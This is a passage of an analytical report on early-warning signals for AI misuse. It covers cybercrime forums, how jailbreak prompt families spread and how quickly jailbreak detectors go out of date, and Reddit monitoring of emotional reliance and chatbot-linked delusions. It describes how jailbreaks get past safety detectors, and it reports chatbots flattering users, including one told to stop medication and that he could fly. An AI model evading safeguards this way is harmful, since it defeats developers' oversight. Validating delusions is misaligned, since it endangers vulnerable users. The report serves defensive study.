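The most serious activity may also be missing from forums. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that sophisticated attackers rarely share information or tools there. This objection applies especially to CrimeBB, because the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied are open to anyone.

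Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods do not stay secret for long on these forums, because someone starts selling a tool, a guide or technical support, as happened with earlier criminal innovations. They found no such market for AI-assisted hacking. The reply is convincing about ordinary cybercrime, where selling tools is often an easier way to make money than using them, but much less so about government spies, who don't need the money and have strong reasons to stay off the forums.

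The two views therefore apply to different groups. Forums exaggerated what malicious chatbots could do and gave little or no warning of state-backed attacks. Professional gangs, such as those behind ransomware, fall in between and are harder to judge, because they recruit and trade on the forums but also have reason to hide their methods.

A study could settle much of this by collecting attacks in which company logs or seized computers confirm that the attacker used AI. Researchers would date each technique and search an archive such as CrimeBB for earlier mentions. The share with an earlier mention would roughly measure the forums' recall. To estimate precision, the researchers would randomly sample claims from the same forums, test the products on offer and follow the claims for a year. Police who seize a forum could also check whether members discuss AI more seriously in private messages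 than in public.

The list of confirmed attacks would be incomplete. Only about 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, according to a US Justice Department figure cited in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, and investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The cases they can confirm would tend to involve careless attackers using commercial models.

Some easier measures are available in the meantime. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products that claim to use AI, but acknowledges that advertising doesn't show adoption. This share would presumably have jumped in the summer of 2023 because of products that barely worked. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge to make abusive images that mainstream models refuse to produce. If the price rises, the safeguards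 are probably making the work harder. The prices customers pay are better evidence than sellers' descriptions, although outsiders may see only the asking prices.

### Newer models and older findings

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that Dupont and colleagues' findings are probably out of date, because their data end in July 2025. Hughes and colleagues worried that their own study was out of date too, and extended it to 10 July 2026 by reading another 575 threads.

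From January 2026, forum members quickly took up Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate programmers were doing. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and scammers began selling fake access to Claude. Sophos noticed more offers to hire or work with AI specialists over the same period. But most of the code was still for routine parts of a criminal business, and beginners still struggled. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

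The complaints about bad code from 2025 are now the most out of date, because newer models are far better than the ones they concerned. Most malicious chatbots were still repackaged commercial models in June 2026, according to Rapid7. The limits on profit may last longer, because a fraudster still has to find victims, avoid bans and move the money, and better code solves none of these problems. AI agents might solve them if they become good at the tedious work that takes up most of a criminal's day. By mid-2026 Hughes and colleagues were seeing some discussion of agents doing administrative tasks and running bots, which they had hardly seen before.

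The data include very little about the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled researchers. The warning came from Anthropic's tests, and forum members heard about the model from the announcement. Some were sceptical and others speculated about what they might do with such a model. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, but if an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers will be able to run it without safeguards or logs. Investigators would then depend more on what attackers leave on victims' computers and what they choose to say on forums.

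## How jailbreaks spread between Reddit, Discord and websites

Members of cybercrime forums mostly wanted an ordinary chatbot that would not refuse them, and a jailbreak is the easiest way to get one. Because a jailbreak is just text, people can copy it from site to site in seconds. Most sites record the date of each copy, so researchers can measure how long a jailbreak takes to spread from one community to another.

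In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked how jailbreaks spread during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags. Chatbots have changed so much since then that the prompts are now of historical interest, but the record of when they were shared is still some of the best evidence on how such material spreads.

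| Platform | Sources | Posts collected | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 subreddits | 168,687 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,246 | 469 |
| Websites for sharing prompts | 3 | not applicable | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | not applicable | 2 |

The post counts for Reddit and Discord are not comparable, though they make Discord look like a far richer source. Shen and colleagues collected every post from the three subreddits, including the general ChatGPT forum, but only posts from prompt-sharing channels on Discord.

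Outsiders can also see Reddit posts more easily than Discord posts. Public archives held the subreddits' posts back to their first day, so the researchers could download them without joining anything. For Discord, they searched a public directory of servers, inspected the 20 largest results for "ChatGPT" and found six with suitable channels. After joining, they could read the old posts too. A Discord server can therefore provide a good dated record, but only to somebody who already knows which server to join. Communities that list their servers in a directory are presumably the least secretive ones.

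### Sorting the prompts into families

People rarely pass on a jailbreak unchanged, so Shen and colleagues had to recognise modified copies. They compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They linked prompts whose similarity was above 0.5, where 1 means identical, and then used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups, which gave 131 families. A family arrives on a platform on the date of its earliest prompt there.

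The method follows copies well but would miss an idea rewritten from scratch. A family may also have appeared earlier on a site outside the sample, such as X or 4chan.

About nine in ten families of jailbreak prompts had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families on two sources over 42 days before it disappeared. The researchers focused on the 11 largest families, which on average involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days.

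### Twenty-three days on average, 142 in one case

Large families of jailbreak prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, an average of 23 days after their first appearance. The most widespread family appeared on one subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. A developer who read the right subreddit every day could have seen a prompt a few weeks before it reached the websites, where anyone could look for it.

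One family spread very differently, starting on Discord and taking 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found members asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected. The family's last recorded prompt came 159 days after its first, so someone watching only Reddit would have discovered the family 17 days before that last prompt. Delays could also be longer than 142 days, because a family that never left a closed server outside the sample would not appear in the data.

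This exception probably also inflates the average. Two of the 11 large families appeared on only one website, so they had no lag to measure. If the 23 days are a simple mean over the other nine, leaving out the slow family lowers the average to about 12 days. Part of the lag may reflect when the websites were active. One of the three has no recorded prompts before February 2023 and stopped updating after May, so it could not have listed a January prompt promptly or an August prompt at all.

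The order in which jailbreaks reached the platforms was changing by the end of the study. Reddit and Discord supplied most new jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than three-quarters of them. Some of the later families started on websites, and people increasingly used the forums to advertise them. Anyone who chose to monitor Reddit and Discord based on the first eight months would have been watching the wrong platforms by autumn.

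### A lag between platforms is not a lead over harm

The 23 days are the time between two postings, and neither date marks when harm occurred. A reader of the original subreddit could use a prompt the day it was posted, and the people most inclined to misuse it were perhaps the most likely to be reading. Shen and colleagues tested whether chatbots would answer prohibited questions, but not whether anyone used the answers. Calculating a usable lead time would require knowing when a jailbreak began to cause widespread harm, which nobody has established for any of the 131 families.

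The 23 days also start at the first trace, when little distinguished the prompts that would spread from the rest. If a monitor had raised an alert for every new family, about 8% of the alerts (11 of 131) would have been for large families. Waiting for more copies would have improved precision but used up some of the 23 days.

Following the most active people would not have helped much either. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 shared them over more than 100 days, at about nine prompts each, or roughly 250 of the 1,405 prompts. That is much less concentrated than the repackaging of safety-removed models on Hugging Face, where three accounts made half the copies. A monitor would also have needed 100 days to identify the 28 long-term accounts.

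Many of the prompts did not match their tags. Another group of researchers later checked 2,674 entries from the same project, including repeat postings, and found that only about a third were general-purpose jailbreaks, prompts that can be combined with any harmful request. More than a thousand of the others were long stories meant to get a chatbot to produce explicit content.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

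That check comes from *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which studied how useful new jailbreak examples are to a developer. A developer can protect its chatbot with a detector, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks suspected jailbreaks. Retraining the detector is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the chatbot, so the detector is the obvious place to use a newly discovered prompt.

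Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it after that. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week. To compare versions fairly, they set each one to block one harmless request in 1,000 by mistake. Over the whole period, the version without retraining caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained version caught 99.7%. Retraining worked equally well whether people or the previous week's detector labelled the new examples, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for that detector to label them correctly.

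Human labels mattered more when the detector started with less labelled data. With one week of labelled data and a looser limit of three mistakes per 1,000, a detector trained on its own verdicts caught 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for one trained on new human labels every week. With monthly retraining, the first detector caught 95.6% and the second still caught 99.8%.

At the scale of a popular chatbot, a difference of a few points affects many requests, and detectors also make many mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, about half of the alarms from even the best detector would be false.

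A developer hardly needs the forums to track gradual change, since new variants appear in its own traffic as soon as customers try them. Forum posts could be more valuable when somebody invents a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tried their retrained detector on two types of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that succeeded. A second system, which tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model and ignores its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts. Monitoring forums could also alert analysts to new attacks, if the inventors post them somewhere public.

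The finding that jailbreaks change slowly may be partly a product of the data. For privacy reasons, companies do not let outsiders study real user traffic, so Piet and colleagues simulated some of it. About 3,000 of their jailbreak attempts reuse 76 prompts from one website, drawn at random each day, weighted by the votes each prompt had or was gaining. Shen and colleagues report that this site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, much of the later change in that part of the data would reflect shifting votes for old prompts, which a detector can keep up with more easily than new ones. The study also left out attacks spread over several messages.

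### Reddit closes its main jailbreak forum

By 2025, Discord seemed to have become a richer source of jailbreaks than Reddit. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran automated collectors on several platforms from January to May of that year and ended up with 198 distinct prompts. Discord supplied 43%, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and security forums 8%. None came from X, although the collectors covered it.

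Gasmi and colleagues recorded where they found each prompt but did not follow it from site to site, so their data cannot show that jailbreaks take shape on Discord before moving to slower platforms, as they claim. They also covered only public, English-language servers. The 2,800 unique prompts that qualified for assessment are hard to reconcile with the daily stream of about 2.1 million posts they describe. When they tried the prompts, in many altered versions, on nine commercial models, only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, which gives an idea of how many false alarms such a collection would cause.

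On 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its best-known jailbreaking forum. The subreddit had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when it was banned, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. The ban notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Reddit seems to have given no fuller reason. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece, argues that the rule does not obviously fit what members were doing. Some users guessed that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to sell data to AI companies. At about the same time, X announced new terms that prohibit jailbreaking, effective from 15 January 2026.

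PiunikaWeb reported that members were already filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. Nobody appears to have counted them, so it is unclear how much of the community survived the move. If most active members moved to Discord, the lags of 2023 are a poor guide to the present, because outsiders have lost access to the place where many jailbreak families first became visible.

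Reddit is also becoming harder to monitor. In August 2026 the company said it would gradually restrict new requests for access to its data (The Next Web, 2026). It also planned to end its RSS feeds, which deliver new posts automatically, on 13 November. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements, there is no replacement for people who follow communities they do not moderate. A person can still read a subreddit, but a small research team would have trouble repeating what Shen and colleagues did.

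### What developers say they watch

Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and one of the websites, but only one developer had acknowledged the findings by the time the paper was submitted. OpenAI was evidently working on the problem anyway. When the researchers tested the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than 10% of the time.

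The companies' recent statements mostly concern reports people send them and what they can see in their own systems. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme that pays people for reporting safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks. Researchers can apply to join occasional private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological risks. A hobbyist who finds a general jailbreak therefore has little financial reason to report it to OpenAI before sharing it on Discord.

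Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a team to watch "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock and a bounty programme for jailbreaks that might help with cyberattacks. The company also runs detectors on requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse. The announcement does not mention monitoring Reddit or Discord. However, its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks includes how easily an attacker could find one, with a high score for those already widely known online, so someone has to check which jailbreaks are circulating.

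The announcement followed the most consequential jailbreak report so far, which came from company researchers rather than hobbyists. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past its safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July.

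Public claims about the same model were less useful as a warning. A well-known jailbreaker announced success on X and posted screenshots, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. The security company ZeroFox saw a user on the cybercrime forum Exploit ask whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models, which shows interest but not ability. Even the Amazon report was disputed, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

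The episode gives a rough idea of how long a response takes. By 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, Anthropic had a new detector that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The work may have taken less time, because the company was also negotiating with the government. In 2023, prompts took an average of 23 days to reach the websites, so an 18-day response would leave five days to spare, and none if a monitor had taken a week to notice the prompt.

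Companies have good reason to rely on their own logs. The Discord members who kept their prompts off Reddit for 142 days still sent them through OpenAI's computers whenever they used them on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to recognise those prompts among millions of ordinary requests, and with a copy from the Discord server it would have known what to look for. Open-weight models leave no such logs, so the Discord server may be the only place where an outsider could see a prompt used on them.

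## Emotional reliance and delusions in posts about ChatGPT

People who rely on ChatGPT for comfort have been much more open on Reddit than jailbreakers, some of whom kept their prompts off the site to avoid attention. Thousands have posted on r/ChatGPT about using it as a therapist or growing fond of it. These posts became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. They offer the best-measured example of lead time so far, because researchers have worked out the dates on which a monitor could have raised an alert.

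GPT-4o became notorious for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that examples spread across social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update on 29 April. Within weeks, journalists reported that some users had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT.

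### Sorting three years of posts into topics

Dai and colleagues analysed r/ChatGPT posts from December 2022 to November 2025. A handful of very active users could not have produced the trends alone, because about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times.

The researchers drew their topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. An embedding model turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learned 128 recurring patterns in these numbers, so that it could roughly rebuild any post's numbers from just four patterns. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, named each pattern as a topic, such as "login problems". The researchers dropped 42 topics that were generic, rare, or about image generation or product releases, and had the language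 model label every post for the remaining 86. Two simpler statistical methods found most of the same topics, including therapy, so the results do not depend on using a sparse autoencoder.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, and only 364 were about both. People who wrote about therapy used words such as "trauma" and "anxiety", while those who wrote about attachment used "personality" and "friend" and were much more likely to have given the chatbot a name.

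To find out when each trend began, Dai and colleagues fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases:

share(*t*) = *a* + Σⱼ *g*ⱼ · max(0, *t* − *τ*ⱼ).

Here *a* is the starting level, *τ*ⱼ is the date of release *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the change in slope on that date. Each release's term is zero before its date. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and accepted a bend if at least half of the fits included it. A bend on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out, appeared in 79 of the fits for therapy and 63 of those for attachment. Both topics had been roughly flat before.

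The method can date a change only to a release on its list. The neighbouring dates were 10 January and 30 July 2024, so the result shows only that a change in mid-May fits the data better than one in January or July. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature on 29 April, which let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and could well have encouraged attachment. That date was not on the list, so the method would probably have attributed any effect of the memory feature to GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues mention the feature and do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

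### How the monitor works

The change in trend in May 2024 is easy to see with three years of data. Dai and colleagues also designed a monitor, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), that processes the posts day by day, using only those written up to that point.

As a baseline, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 topics on the first 16 weeks of posts, up to 23 March 2023. They recorded its error *ε*, which measures how badly it rebuilds the posts from their topics.

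Each day the monitor then tests whether the topics still describe what people are writing. It assumes that they do, meaning that

error on new posts ≤ *β* · *ε*,

where *β* is a tolerance that the researchers set at 1.05. If the evidence against this becomes strong enough, the monitor builds a new set of topics from all the posts so far. This happened only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. At the last rebuild, for example, a topic about Google's Bard chatbot disappeared and one about its successor, Gemini, took its place.

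The monitor also tests whether particular topics are growing. A person chooses which ones to watch, and for each the monitor assumes that

*s*ₜ ≤ *β* · *s̄*,

where *s*ₜ is the share of day *t*'s posts that touch on the topic and *s̄* is its average share up to the day the test began. With *β* at 1.05, an alert means that the topic has grown by more than 5%.

Checking every day creates a problem for ordinary statistical tests. A test with a 10% false-alarm rate, repeated daily for a month on a topic that never changes, would give at least one false alarm about 96% of the time if the days were independent. PuLSE avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets that the topic has grown. It starts with an imaginary pot of £1, and each day the pot changes to

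*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ · (1 + *λ*ₜ(*s*ₜ − *β* · *s̄*)).

The stake *λ*ₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier days. It starts at 0 and rises as the bets pay off. The monitor raises an alert when the pot exceeds 1/*α*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate the researchers will accept. They chose 10%, so the pot has to exceed £10.

If the topic has not grown beyond the limit, the bets on average lose money or break even. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at £10 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. The 10% limit therefore applies to the whole test, even if it is checked daily.

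Suppose a topic has appeared in 10% of past posts, which makes the limit 10.5%. Its share then rises to 14.5% and stays there. With the full stake of 1, the pot grows by 4% a day and passes £10 on day 59. If the share had stayed at 10%, the pot would have shrunk by 0.5% a day.

Watching more topics makes a false alarm more likely, so the monitor divides the 10% limit on that risk among them. With three topics, each gets 3.3% and its pot has to exceed £30, which takes 87 days in the example. With all 64 topics, each pot has to exceed £640, which takes 165 days. Watching 64 topics takes less than three times as long as watching one because the pot grows exponentially. A person can also add a topic after noticing something odd, provided its test starts with a new pot and uses only later posts.

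Rebuilding the topics has a separate, stricter threshold, about £106 for the first rebuild. The threshold keeps the expected share of unnecessary rebuilds to 10% or less.

These guarantees cover only statistical errors, a narrower category than the false alarms that wear out analysts. If posts thanking ChatGPT grow by 6%, an alert is statistically correct even if nobody needs to act on it. Over the three years, more than a dozen topics outside the emotional group also grew, including slow replies, lost conversations and organising chat histories. Anyone watching all 64 topics would probably have received alerts about several of these and still had to decide which deserved attention.

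### Alerts from October 2024

The dates on which PuLSE would have raised alerts depend on how many topics it monitored. The test began when GPT-4o came out for the first and last topics in the table, and in September 2023 for the others.

| Topic | Watched alone | One of three topics | One of 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
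| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 1 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 5 March 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 28 May 2025 |

The quality of the topics mattered more than their number. The original topics from March 2023 included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but tests based on it never raised an alert. Dai and colleagues think this was because it captured later posts about therapy too poorly. The earliest alert came from a topic in the April 2024 rebuild, just before GPT-4o's release. Without that rebuild, someone watching "medical and psychological advice" would have waited at least another month for an alert, and someone watching "gratitude" would have received an early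 alert but had no obvious reason to worry about it.

Dai and colleagues present October 2024 as months ahead of public awareness, but the lead time depends heavily on what counts as public awareness. The next table measures lead time from 29 October, the date of the alert with three topics.

| Possible date of recognition | What happened | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o discusses emotional reliance | Minus two to three months |
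| 25 October 2024 | *The Washington Post* publishes an article on AI therapy | Minus 4 days |
| March 2025 | OpenAI publishes a four-week experiment on users' emotional responses | About five months |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic update | 182 days |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on delusions | Six to seven months |

The press already knew that people were using chatbots as therapists by the time the alert would have arrived. OpenAI also knew that emotional reliance was a possible risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company had been "closely tracking" such use "for the past year or so". If that is accurate, OpenAI began tracking it before the monitor would have issued an alert. The 182 days fairly measure the lead over public recognition that ChatGPT's behaviour had become a problem, but not over recognition that people were confiding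 in it.

According to Dai and colleagues, most of the coverage in late 2024 consisted of personal stories, from which nobody could tell whether the practice was spreading. The monitor could have provided measurements showing that it was, at least on r/ChatGPT. An analyst could easily have read the posts behind the alert, since there were only about two a day about therapy over the three years.

Many of those posts would have seemed like good news. One in five of the posts about therapy alone also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. In a typical example, which the researchers wrote themselves to protect users' privacy, the user praises ChatGPT for being more patient than a human therapist. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may be better off with a chatbot than with nothing. The alert would have justified studying these users and testing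 new versions of ChatGPT for sycophancy, but it would not have shown that anyone was being harmed, and nobody could have used it to predict that OpenAI would release a particularly sycophantic update the following April.

The reconstruction also benefited from hindsight. Dai and colleagues designed PuLSE after emotional reliance had become a public issue, and they selected the therapy topics by hand. Someone choosing in March 2023 might have preferred topics about cheating in schools or job losses. GPT-4.1 mini, the language model that named the topics, belongs to a family released in April 2025, although an older model could probably have named them too. The researchers did publish results for many settings, including some that gave late alerts or none. Monitoring all 64 topics removes the need to guess the right one, and the alert about emotional reliance would still have come 134 days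 before OpenAI withdrew the update.

The researchers have begun a better test by running a website that applies their methods to new posts every day. If they record every alert and what came of it, they can eventually report PuLSE's precision on events whose outcome nobody knew beforehand.

### Two per cent of messages, 30% of complaints

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A product manager might reasonably have treated emotional use as a minor matter based on that figure.

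OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and initially retired GPT-4o, whose manner many users found warmer. Over the next week r/ChatGPT received 4,898 posts, or about 700 a day, compared with the usual 125. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints from users who hated the new version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o, or had lost conversations. Of these, 164 also carried a therapy or attachment label. When they looked more closely at the complaints about GPT-4o's removal and lost conversations, they found another 242 that were also emotional, expressing, for example, grief or anger at new limits on companionship. Together, the two groups made up 406 of the 1,332 complaints, or 30.5%. Rowe and colleagues came across similar grief over discontinued companions in their wider scan of Reddit.

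The two percentages measure different things. One is a share of all messages, most of which nobody would post about. The other is a share of complaints in the week when attached users had the most reason to complain. The 406 posts made up about 8% of everything on the subreddit that week. Still, if the people behind 1.9% of messages were also 1.9% of users, they complained about 23 times as often as everyone else. Emotional use was a small part of what people did with ChatGPT, but it mattered a great deal to some of them.

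An alert in October 2024 might also have been most useful here, because the forum contained a fairly specific warning and OpenAI would have had more than nine months to act on it before retiring GPT-4o. Over the three years, complaints of a recent drop in quality appeared in 6.6% of posts about attachment alone, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of posts about therapy alone. Someone who had read the attachment posts could have told OpenAI that these users would take the loss of a familiar model badly, and the company could have checked this by asking them.

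### A psychiatrist's prediction

The most serious concern about sycophantic chatbots is that they may encourage delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them. People often call this "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, stress that the term is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis.

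The earliest well-known warning came from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases. As Dolan (2025) explains in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard argued that a chatbot seems like a person although the user knows it is a machine, and that this tension might feed delusions, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. His made-up examples included a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who thinks they have devised a plan to save the planet. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, he calls his original concern a "gut feeling" from trying ChatGPT himself.

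The editorial appeared 14 months before PuLSE's first alert and 21 months before the *Rolling Stone* article. No earlier Reddit post describing such a case seems to be known, though nobody appears to have searched for one systematically. Østergaard knew how delusions develop and could see how chatbots behaved, so he did not need to wait for user reports.

This example, too, is selected in hindsight. Academics published many warnings about ChatGPT in 2023, and people now remember this one because cases followed. Readers also could not have learned from the editorial how many people would be affected or when. It would have been most useful alongside monitoring, because it would have given an analyst a reason to watch posts about sentience and spirituality that otherwise just looked eccentric.

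### The cases of spring 2025

In late April 2025 a teacher posted on r/ChatGPT about a partner who thought ChatGPT was revealing the secrets of the universe to him. *Rolling Stone* reported on the thread and several similar cases in early May. According to Dolan, the chatbot had given the teacher's partner titles such as "spiral starchild". Other people described spouses who were convinced the chatbot was alive. Dai and colleagues know of no press report of psychosis linked to ChatGPT before the *Rolling Stone* article.

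The thread gave only a few days' warning. PuLSE could have raised its alert about spirituality and metaphysics earlier, on 5 March if it monitored only that topic or on 4 April if it also monitored two others. If it monitored all 64 topics, the alert would have come on 28 May, after the article. Even the March alert would have been hard to interpret, because people write about spirituality for many reasons and the monitor does not distinguish a philosophical conversation from a delusion. The alert about sentience came earlier still, but an increase in posts asking whether ChatGPT is conscious could have had many innocent explanations.

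More reports followed in June. *The New York Times* described a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation, then spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it. ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking his medication and told him that he could fly if he truly believed it. Views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June. He had also been receiving emails from users and their relatives about similar episodes. In July he submitted a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

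Press reports and emails rarely include a proper psychiatric assessment, so doctors began publishing their own cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who had no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot at first told her it could not replace him. As she pressed it over another sleepless night, it said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later assured her, "You're not crazy." She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours, and her delusions went away with treatment.

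The chat logs make this much better evidence than a relative's recollection, but they do not establish what caused the illness. The woman was also taking a prescription stimulant, had hardly slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she fell ill again, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The relapse suggests that a less compliant chatbot was not enough to protect her.

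*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a similar problem in a man in his 30s, whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had triggered his manic episode, so the chatbot probably made an existing illness worse. Mania can also lead to heavy chatbot use, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Østergaard is "quite certain" that there is a causal link but says his opinion is no substitute for testing it.

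### How common are these delusions?

The best published estimate of prevalence comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a hospital system in Tennessee. Clinicians there searched the medical records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for AI-related terms, kept patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the remaining notes.

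A keyword search of the records found 73 patients. For 28 of them, or 0.013% of everyone in the records, using a chatbot had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes. Counting keyword matches alone would therefore have overstated the number of cases of apparent harm more than twofold.

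Of the 28 people whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This fits Østergaard's original prediction, which was about vulnerable people rather than users in general.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases dated from after GPT-4o's release. That period made up 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess is not strong evidence against the model, because far more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians who had read the news were more likely to ask about them. ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation, though they cite simulations in which GPT-4o handled long conversations particularly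 badly and a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusions.

A Danish study gives a somewhat higher figure. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a region of 1.4 million people, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots and judged that 38 patients, about 0.07%, might have come to harm. Eleven of the 38 had worsening delusions. That is about 0.02% of all the patients, close to the Tennessee figure. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes became more frequent over time, but part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

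OpenAI's estimate is much larger in absolute terms. In October 2025 the company said that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin calculate that this would be about 560,000 people a week. This percentage is hardly comparable with the one from Bergson and colleagues, although they consider the two consistent. Theirs is the share of mental health patients whose doctors recorded a harmful chatbot interaction at some point in more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who seemed unwell in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. Many of those 560,000 people would have been ill anyway, and because the condition is so rare, many others may have been flagged by mistake.

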